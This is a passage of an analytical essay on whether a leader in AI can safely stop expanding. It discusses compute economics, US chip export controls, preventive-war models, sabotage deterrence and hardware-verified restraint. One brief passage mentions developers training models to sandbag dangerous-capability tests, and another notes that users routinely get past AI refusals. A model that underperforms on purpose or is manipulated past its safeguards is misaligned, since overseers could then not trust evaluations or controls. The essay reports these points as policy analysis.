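Followers stay so close partly because repeating what someone else has done takes less computation over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by roughly two thirds each year. A follower therefore needs about a third as much computation as the leader did after one year, and a ninth after two. To get further ahead, the leader has to pay for bigger training runs, and the largest ones have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. China's DeepSeek V4-Pro almost matched GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index about eight months after GPT-5 came out. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek used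 roughly a seventh of the computation, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

These lags fit the simple exponential case better than the accelerating one. For three years, followers have remained some months behind, and leaders have kept their lead only by constantly releasing better models. If a leader stopped, competitors would probably catch up within a year.

But these lags are for leading developers that sell their models and often explain how they made them. A ruler who kept his best system secret would give rivals less to copy, so he might stay ahead for longer. His lead could also be larger than outsiders knew. OpenAI has already kept a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from the public, and an index of released models leaves out such systems.

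### Companies and the cost of staying ahead

An AI company can't easily stop expanding either, because its competitors are still growing. Suppose a company owns 30% of the world's AI computing power and retires a fifth of its chips every year, while the world's total doubles each year. To keep its share, it must buy 1.2 times the computing power it already owns every year. If it only replaces the chips it retires, its share falls to 15% after one year and 7.5% after two. If the rest of the world stopped growing, the company could keep its share by replacing only the chips it retires.

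A company that doubles its computing power when its competitors do the same gains no power over them, so this kind of growth isn't quite expansion in the sense that matters for rulers. The company does, however, need more electricity, land and money every year.

How quickly chips age is uncertain. They usually become uneconomic before they break, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In 2025 Amazon shortened the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years.

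Long contracts make it harder to slow down. In November 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, or $175 billion a year on average. Its annualised revenue was then a little over $20 billion. A company in that position has to grow several times over to pay its bills. OpenAI chose to sign the contracts, but if it had held back, a bolder competitor might have taken the computing power.

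Growth on that scale has turned out to be possible. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the annualised revenue of OpenAI's rival Anthropic above $65 billion, but adds that the latest open models can do many of the coding tasks that produced this revenue. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older, both solved some tasks every time. On those tasks, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, and Claude cost $12.50. A company that stopped improving its models could therefore soon be charging over forty times as much as a competitor for the same work.

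Some companies have profited from a lead for much longer. Google has handled around 90% of the world's web searches for well over a decade and has made enormous profits from them. In 2021 it paid more than $26 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, and in 2024 an American court ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly. The business was profitable enough to pay for its own defence, so Google's position was stable in a sense, but the company kept working to protect it.

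AI models may be harder to defend in this way, because a business that uses one through a standard software interface can often switch to another with little effort. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee a lead either. Intel was the world's best chip manufacturer for decades, and in the 2010s it spent far more on research than TSMC while also paying large sums to its shareholders, but TSMC still overtook it. Intel remains in business, however, as a company can lose its lead and become an ordinary company. Stopping is therefore safer for a company's owners than for a ruler, who may go to prison if he loses his lead.

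A leading company can also buy its competitors. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete", and the company bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. These purchases removed two competitors, but a few years later Facebook lost much of its audience to TikTok, a Chinese-owned rival it had not bought. In November 2025 a federal judge cited competition from TikTok and YouTube when he ruled that the company, by then called Meta, did not hold an illegal monopoly. An AI company that bought its competitors would still have to compete with Chinese laboratories, which Beijing is unlikely to let it buy.

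Forethought describes how a company could turn a temporary lead in AI into a permanent one. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the available computing power. Then, before anyone caught up, it would have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world has. The world has about $400 trillion of such capital, far too much for the company to buy. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion.

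Davidson first estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after the arrival of AGI. At that rate, the company would finish the nine months with $1.7 trillion. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible because the company would have much better AI by then, though he still thinks the scenario unlikely. Throughout the nine months, the company would have to keep its own government from intervening. Even with its lead, it would have no opportunity to stop expanding until the race was over.

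### Holding China back with chip controls

A country can try to preserve its lead by denying its rivals what they need. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machinery to make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, which kept them within the limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), changed the limits to cover those versions too. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, describe the new rules as an attempt to close loopholes and to stop China from buying or making certain high-end chips. Nvidia then designed another permitted chip, the H20.

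Chinese companies could also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries, so from November 2023 exporters needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. In December 2024 the bureau restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips rely on and of more foreign goods made with American technology. A month later, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) proposed to control chip exports to most of the world and, for the first time, the weights of the most advanced closed models. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

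In little more than two years, controls on shipments to one country had grown into a plan that covered most countries, but the new Trump administration never enforced it. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of the H20 to China, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In September it extended its blacklist of foreign companies to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year six weeks after issuing it. The suspension was part of a truce in which China postponed new controls on rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need. China's ability to withhold these metals got the United States to back down.

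In January 2026 the United States went further and agreed to consider sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Shipments of a product to China couldn't exceed half of what American customers received, and buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. Nvidia would pay the US government a quarter of the revenue, giving it a financial interest in approving the sales.

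The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, from three unnamed sources, that the head of the bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. The New York Times visited one approved buyer's address, in an industrial park near Beijing, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. But the bureau's head told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). So the change in policy may have had little effect on China's computing power by then.

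Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. American authorities allege that intermediaries smuggled $2.5 billion in servers with Nvidia chips to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*. Companies can also use chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. In 2024, US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and a major buyer of Nvidia chips. They suspected that some of its chips were going to China.

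On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on AI chip exports to China and embargoed nations. Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations* reports that the department had resisted the restrictions for some time, and that the Treasury Secretary and other senior officials pushed them through.

Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is low, since DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 similar chips. Data centres must find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Johnson's *Commerce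 moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on.

This history somewhat supports the idea that an actor who wants to hold others back must keep extending its control. The US government began by monitoring chip exports and now wants to know who rents computers in Brazil. Each time it blocked one way of getting computing power, buyers and sellers had a reason to look for another. It also had to restrain American companies, as Davidson expected, and they resisted.

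The US government repeatedly loosened its chip export controls or left gaps in them, and American models stayed ahead throughout. That suggests the lead didn't depend on every new restriction. It may not have depended much on the controls at all, since American companies also started with more money and computing power. No one can observe how far behind Chinese models would have been without the controls. But the controls clearly caused some difficulty, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

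The controls also give China a reason to replace what it can't buy. Huawei makes AI chips that are less capable than Nvidia's best, and in 2025 the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 even though the United States was willing to sell it. If Chinese chips become good enough, the American controls will lose most of their effect, and the United States will have given up sales that might have kept Chinese companies dependent on it. If they don't, the controls will hold China back more as AI development needs more computing power. A leader has to decide without knowing which will happen, and its rivals can see what it does. President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in China in the same week as the November rule, and Asianet Newsable reports that some American officials expected Beijing to wait until he had left before responding.

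## Frightened rivals, preventive war and promises of restraint

Rivals who see a country pulling ahead in AI can try to catch up, or they can attack while they still have a chance of winning. They could attack even if the leading country sincerely wants to stop expanding. According to the German foreign minister's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, told him in the early summer of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. This fear depended on how strong Russia would soon be, not on anything it was planning. Historians disagree about how much the fear contributed to the war.

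### Why rivals may not believe a promise to stop

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why the two sides sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that nothing binds a side that is gaining power to keep its promises once it is stronger. The same commitment problem can set generals against a ruler who is automating his army. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war through this problem even when both sides know everything about each other.

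A simple model shows when this happens. Suppose the two sides are bargaining over a total value of 1. The rising side would win a war now with probability p₁ and a later war with probability p₂. War destroys a share d of the total, and both sides value a later gain at δ times the same gain now.

By fighting now, the declining side can expect (1 − p₁)(1 − d). If it waits, the rising side will be able to get p₂(1 − d) by fighting, so it won't settle for less than that, whatever it promises today. At today's value that comes to δp₂(1 − d). Even if the rising side gives up everything else, the declining side gets at most 1 − δp₂(1 − d). It therefore attacks if

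(1 − p₁)(1 − d) > 1 − δp₂(1 − d),

which rearranges to

δp₂ − p₁ > d / (1 − d).

Suppose two countries are evenly matched today, one of them will have a 95% chance of winning a war next year, and δ is 0.9. The left-hand side is 0.355, so the declining country attacks if war would destroy less than about 26% of what is at stake. At nuclear levels of destruction it does not attack. Since the left-hand side can't exceed 1, no shift in power justifies a war that would destroy more than half of what is at stake.

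The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the rising country took ten years to go from 50% to 95%, gaining 4.5 points a year, the left-hand side would be slightly below zero every year. The two countries could then settle peacefully at each step, even if war would do them almost no harm. AI is worrying here because it might squeeze decades of change in relative power into a year or two.

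A leader that could visibly freeze its strength would also be safe from this kind of attack, because its rivals would gain nothing by acting early. But if the rivals are catching up, the leader becomes the declining side. A leader with a 95% chance of winning today and a 50% chance next year attacks if war would destroy less than about 29% of what is at stake. It might attack even if it wants nothing its rivals own, because it can't be sure how they will behave as equals.

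The model assumes that the two countries agree on each side's chances of winning, that they can divide what they want in any proportion, and that one war would settle everything. It leaves out allies and moral objections. It also treats annihilation as no worse than losing everything peacefully, which makes war look better than it would to a government that would rather be dominated than destroyed.

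Governments have often been more cautious than the model implies. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and expected to lose it, but didn't attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it. States have been more willing to bomb the programmes of much weaker countries, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and as the United States and Israel did in Iran in 2025.

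### How much power is enough

The realist school of international relations also starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce their promises. Realists disagree about how a state should respond. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), says it should take as much power as it can get. Every great power can hurt the others, and none can be sure what the others intend now or will intend in ten years. Since a state can't tell how much power it will need later, it is safest being much stronger than everyone else. This view, called offensive realism, resembles Alcibiades's claim that Athens could not decide where its empire should stop.

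Even so, Mearsheimer thinks a state can eventually stop expanding. Armies have great difficulty crossing oceans to attack another great power, so in his view a state can realistically dominate only its own region, as the United States dominates the Americas. It then defends the existing order and tries to prevent other states from dominating their regions. He makes an exception for a state able to destroy its rivals without fear of nuclear retaliation, which he thinks could dominate the world.

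Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is the starting point for defensive realism. He argues that states mainly want to keep their position, and that reaching for much more is self-defeating because other states will join forces against them. After uniting Germany in 1871, Otto von Bismarck declared it satisfied and kept France isolated for nearly two decades. His successors let a treaty with Russia lapse and built a fleet to challenge Britain's, and by 1907 Germany faced France, Russia and Britain together. This history fits Waltz's argument well, but Moltke worried in 1914 that Germany would fall behind Russia even if it did nothing, which is the sort of danger Mearsheimer stresses.

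Robert Jervis suggested in 1978 that whether a state can make itself secure without frightening anyone depends on technology. It can if defending is easier than attacking and others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI makes the second condition hard to meet, because a data centre used to design vaccines looks the same from outside as one used to design weapons. Nobody knows yet whether AI will make defending easier than attacking.

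### A world with one great power

A leader that was already far ahead might be able to stop expanding because no alliance could match it. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States had reached this position after the Cold War. Its lead in every kind of power was so large that no country could hope to challenge it alone, and each potential challenger would prefer that another take the risk. He expected this arrangement to be peaceful and to last, whereas Waltz expected other states to restore a balance before long.

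No alliance on the scale of the Cold War's has formed against the United States since that war ended, though China has greatly narrowed the gap in power. Yet Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), counted 13 years of war in the United States' first 22 years as the only great power. He argues that a small state that quarrels with the only great power has no other to protect it and so has a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons, and that the great power is then tempted to disarm it by force.

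These wars, such as those in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan, are poor evidence that a dominant state must expand to survive. None of the governments the United States fought could have conquered it, and it remained the strongest country after withdrawing from Afghanistan in defeat. The wars are better evidence that a state with no equal will use force often, because nobody can stop it.

In a later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro argues that a single great power can keep its position if it lets other major states grow richer. Nuclear weapons already protect those states from conquest, so they have little need for an arms race. If the great power tries to hold back their economies, they have more reason to challenge it, and measures such as chip export controls could have this effect. But his argument depends on nuclear weapons continuing to protect those states.

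### What a decisive advantage would change

AI might end that protection by giving one country a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the name "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that this will happen. According to this doctrine, once AI can do AI research, a small lead will grow until nobody can catch up. The leader will then use superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to design new weapons. These might include missile defences and cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating, so the leader could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

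Removing the threat of retaliation would be very hard. Suppose a country survived a surprise attack with 100 nuclear warheads and fired them all. If failures were independent, a defence would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. The country could also hide more warheads or deliver them in some other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Fearon himself as a sceptic who thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

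But rivals would have much more reason to attack early if a decisive advantage were possible. The model above assumes that a later war would destroy as much as a war today. If the rising side could win later without damage, it could claim 0.855 of the total at today's value and leave the declining side at most 0.145. With even odds today, the declining side would then attack if war destroyed less than 71% of what was at stake, compared with 26% before. A full nuclear exchange would still be worse than waiting, but a very destructive conventional war might not be.

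Rivals could also act on a mistaken fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider it far from clear that a decisive advantage is achievable, but think that foreign governments may fear one anyway. Those governments may also treat a company's AI as if it belonged to the company's own government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers, reacting to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, repeatedly described the company's abilities as part of American state power.

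Rendall and his co-authors give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would follow. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 over a threatened change in the balance of power, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. They also think a race would make war over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely.

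It's also harder to compare AI systems than to count missiles. Two governments could each expect to win a war, or one could enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. Either misjudgement could start a war, even if no real shift in power was under way.

The United States may have partly created this fear. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is clearly racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. They warn that if the United States keeps acting as though there were a race, China may feel it has to join one.

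### Sabotage as a deterrent

Rivals may be able to stop a leader without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted a stand-off called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its projects. They might secretly spoil its training runs, launch open cyberattacks or bomb its data centres. No state would make the attempt if they all expected such sabotage.

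In such a world, expanding would be more dangerous than staying put, so a leader would have good reason to stop expanding, even if rivals did not trust one another. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They say that states will want to sabotage one another anyway, so it is better to channel that impulse into a stable system of deterrence.

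The threat works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the proposal assumes a recognisable level of progress at which an attack would still prevent superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the researchers inside have just discovered a much better training method.

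Critics also doubt that sabotage would be effective enough to deter anyone. Wildeford's conclusion is the title of his essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that MAIM's basic threat is not credible, since neither side could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Its author had earlier criticised MAIM with two colleagues from the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

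Past sabotage mostly caused only delays. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more resources into a secret weapons programme. Still, a short delay may matter more in AI. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so delaying American developers by that long could erase their lead.

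The victim would meanwhile strengthen its defences, perhaps by hardening its networks or burying its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if this worked, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. A rival might also strike before the defences were ready. A leader could thus provoke the attack it feared by trying to secure what it already had, even if it wasn't expanding.

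### Making restraint credible

A leader might instead try to persuade its rivals that it won't use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. One difficulty is that a promise made among rough equals has to hold after one of them becomes overwhelmingly strong. The people in charge can also change, or want different things once they have more power. For example, the United States signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972 to limit missile defences, but withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and a president who wanted such defences had taken office.

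Patell and Guest analyse the problem as a game. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. An aggressive leader would gain V by exploiting its advantage, but would suffer a penalty m for breaking its promise. In the basic version of the game, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is control of the world, it is hard to think of a large enough penalty.

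Breaking a public promise would damage a leader's reputation, but that penalty is probably far too small to make the promise believable. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive leader has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, and will spend just as much.

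Patell and Guest suggest that the United States back a promise of restraint by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But the United States would have to keep adding to the chips held abroad as its economy grew. If its economy doubled every year, chips worth 10% of its output today would be worth only about 0.3% of its output five years later. The United States might also retake the chips as part of the same attack.

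The United States could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack. The rival would have to believe that nobody could trick the weapons into detecting an attack that hadn't happened, and that the United States had kept no ordinary weapons that could do the same job. Alternatively, developers could train AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and users have often got them to do things their developers tried to prevent.

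If that problem were solved, AI could make promises much more credible than they have ever been. The lasting institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine could have a fixed goal of leaving other countries alone. But the leader would have to give up the ability to change its own systems' goals, even to correct a mistake. Patell and Guest also note that the same technology could lock in bad principles as firmly as good ones.

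These obstacles are greatest when rivals are sure that they face a ruthless leader on its way to total dominance. More likely, rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether this leader will gain one, and whether the leader would use it against them. If they give each of these an independent 50% chance, there is only a one-in-eight chance that the leader's odds effectively rise from 50% to 95%, which makes p₂ about 56%. The left-hand side of the condition then falls from 0.355 to less than 0.001, so an attack makes sense only if war costs almost nothing.

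Small reassurances are therefore more useful than the basic game implies. They only have to keep rivals' fear below the point at which attacking seems worthwhile, even if they can't prove that the leader is harmless. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over first strikes, including covert ones, and appointing officials with a record of caution. Rendall and colleagues favour sharing research on AI safety, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Reassurance also doesn't have to last forever if rivals expect to catch up.

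Amadori and colleagues report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States wait until it was clearly winning the AI race, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the spread of AI. By then China would have little power left to enforce the bargain. If China foresaw this, it would have the most reason to resist before the offer was made.

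### What chips could verify

Some of these promises would be easier to believe if hardware could verify how AI chips were used. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Opening the case would erase the device's secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. The processor could confirm, for example, that a country had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how the model worked. It could also check roughly where a chip was and restrict a model to approved devices.

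The processor would be less useful for judging what a model could do or what people wanted it for. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The processor could detect a model searching for weaknesses in a computer network, but not whether its operator meant to repair or exploit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose chip could hardly distinguish delivering packages from delivering bombs.

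Countries would also have to prevent cheating during manufacture and look for secret data centres full of ordinary chips. As one of several checks, Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices to look for tampering. This would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device if a government had slipped in 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance if it had slipped in one. A single altered device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

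Aarne and Petrie distinguish two kinds of promise that this hardware might support. A leading country could promise not to get too far ahead, perhaps by accepting a cap on computation or by sharing its best models. Or it could extend its lead but promise not to threaten other countries' independence. Leading countries would much prefer the second promise, because it lets them keep nearly all the benefits of their lead. But inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to confirm that it wasn't developing anything that could defeat nuclear deterrence. Countries that were falling behind would probably demand the first promise while they still had the power to do so.

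States could go further and set the chips to block large training runs unless several governments approved. A government that wanted to leave the agreement could still make ordinary chips, but building enough of them would take time, and other countries might notice. The delay may be the scheme's main benefit, since a slow shift in power gives rivals much less reason to attack than a sudden one.

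Petrie and colleagues estimate from a model that a government would keep to such an agreement if cheating gave it at most a 75% chance of winning, uncontrolled development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning was at most about 1.5 times as good as the agreement. At these limits, cheating and complying are worth roughly the same. If losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for complying. With the same odds, a ruler who thought dominating the world was ten times better than sharing it would cheat.

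The sealed chips don't exist yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect that making them secure enough could take several years. A leader that needed to reassure its rivals sooner would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

### Leaders whom nobody can overrule

The danger also depends on who could restrain the leader at home. Jessica Weeks, in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), compared how often different types of dictatorship started military conflicts in the second half of the twentieth century. She classified them by whether other members of the regime could hold the leader to account and whether the regime was civilian or military. Civilian regimes with an accountable leader, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, were no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. Military juntas and regimes dominated by one man, whether a civilian or an officer, were more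 likely to start them.

Her explanation is that civilian officials who can remove a leader usually don't want to bear the consequences of a failed war. Military officers are more inclined to see force as necessary and effective. A ruler whom nobody can remove has less to lose from defeat, and the men who reach that position are often unusually ambitious and violent. Argentina's junta removed its president, Leopoldo Galtieri, within days of losing the Falklands War in 1982, whereas Saddam Hussein stayed in power after his defeat in Kuwait.

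If AI enforcers let a ruler govern without colleagues who could remove him, Weeks's findings suggest that he would start more conflicts. Replacing generals with machines might reduce the influence of people who favour force, but it would also remove those who might refuse to fight. But Weeks's findings don't establish that sole power makes rulers aggressive, because violent men may be better at seizing it. In that case, AI that gave sole power to a cautious ruler wouldn't necessarily make him aggressive. She also studied how often rulers chose to fight, not whether they had to fight to survive.

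Such a ruler would still have more trouble reassuring other countries. Their governments would know that no colleague, court or parliament could hold him to a promise, and that he could send his army against them without persuading anyone. The automation that protected him from a coup could therefore make an attack from abroad more likely. If he wanted to stop expanding, he would need foreign inspectors in his data centres more than a leader whose colleagues could overrule him would.

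## Whether lasting control must cover the whole world

A ruler with no rivals left would not need to reassure anyone. A regime might need to control the whole world for another reason, even if no rival ever attacks. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that free countries undermine a totalitarian neighbour just by being visibly richer and happier.

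### Openness or isolation

Caplan calls a regime totalitarian if it tries to remake how people think and live, as Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China did. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat. He faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have stayed in power for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then gave up the worst of the terror.

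Those successors could have continued. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan thinks the new leaders had lost faith, probably mainly because they could compare their countries with freer ones. News of foreign wealth leaked to everyone, but senior officials were the most likely to see that wealth for themselves.

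A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it falls behind until some other country can remove it at little risk. From the 1630s Japan's shoguns shut out Europeans, apart from a few Dutch traders. American steam warships forced the country open in the 1850s, and the shogunate fell in 1868. Isolation had worked for over two centuries, long enough for most dictators, and Caplan agrees that it can keep a regime in power for a few generations. It would work for less time if AI made the rest of the world advance much faster.

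A world government would escape the dilemma, which is why Caplan fears one. Its leaders would have no free country to envy and no competitor to keep up with, so they could let the economy and science stagnate. Stagnation might even make the government more secure, since officials can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against dangerous changes.

The evidence for this dilemma is thin. Caplan himself says that there are few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc basically counts as one. Stalin's and Mao's successors also had a much more personal motive than foreign living standards. Stalin had killed many of his senior colleagues, and Mao had twice purged Deng Xiaoping, who later reversed Mao's policies. Survivors had reason to end the terror even without the West for comparison.

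Most dictators hardly face the dilemma. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian regimes often give their citizens a reasonable standard of living and so can safely let them see other countries.

AI could weaken it further. A regime has to isolate itself only if its enforcers and future leaders might lose faith when they see how well people live abroad. If AI systems filled those roles and stayed loyal, the regime could stay open, copy what its rivals invented and keep up with them. Its people might still want to leave, as many East Germans did in 1989. Tens of thousands went west after Hungary opened its border with Austria, and within months the East German government had lost control. But a ruler whose output came from machines could let unhappy people emigrate without losing production he depended on.

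### The basis for Caplan's 5%

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admits this involves guesswork. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If we ignore the cases in between, these estimates imply about a 20% chance that the world unites under one government, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% is about 5%.

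Much of the gap between 0.1% and 25% follows from the definition, because a world government can hardly emerge while there are still some 200 countries. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that lasting tyranny must cover the whole world. The estimates also don't indicate how long a totalitarian regime might last in a single country.

In what it calls a highly simplified calculation, 80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at below 1%. Caplan's estimate of 5% over a thousand years is close to this, since it would come to about 0.5% a century if the risk were spread evenly, though AI would probably make much of the risk come sooner. 80,000 Hours doesn't think such a regime would have to conquer the world. It suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future if a totalitarian group takes over one of the most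 powerful countries and entrenches itself there.

### Orwell's three superstates

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), which Caplan draws on throughout his chapter, depicts tyrannies that last without a world government. Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia divide most of the planet and fight endlessly over the rest, chiefly a region from North Africa to northern Australia that holds about a fifth of humanity.

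According to a banned book inside the novel, nobody wins because the three regimes are so evenly matched, and have such good natural defences, that even two of them together could not conquer the third. Each has almost all the raw materials it needs. After a nuclear war, their rulers realised that a few more bombs would end organised society and their own power with it, so they stopped dropping them. The continuing war helps each regime control its own people, and in this way the three keep one another in power.

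Caplan accepts that such a world could be stable. Officials who travelled would find the same misery abroad, and each state would only have to keep pace with two other stagnant ones. So even on his argument, no single ruler needs to control the whole world, provided that no free country remains. He sees more danger in secession than in conquest, because the more independent states there are, the more likely one is to liberalise and make the others look bad.

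Caplan returned to the novel in 2021 in a series of posts on the economics website Econlib. He found it plausible that no superstate could conquer another. He also pointed out that the real Soviet bloc gained about twenty-five countries between 1945 and 1989 but collapsed anyway.

In a later Econlib post, he wrote that the nuclear truce was probably the least plausible part of the story. Leaders reckless enough to start a nuclear war would be unlikely to stop just short of destruction, because whoever first proposed a ceasefire would look like a traitor, and the enemy might cheat. He also thinks people's fear of vicious foreign enemies is what protects a regime, and rejects Orwell's idea that constant war does so by keeping people poor. A world government would have to do without that fear.

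Another of his comments weakens his earlier argument. He writes that nobody invades a nuclear power, so the Kim family can ignore world opinion however backward North Korea becomes. That is a little too strong, since Ukrainian troops entered Russia in 2024, but no invader has ever overthrown a nuclear-armed government. If that pattern holds, a nuclear-armed regime can isolate itself and fall far behind and still be safe from conquest. It would need to control its rivals only if one of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage that made the regime's nuclear weapons useless.

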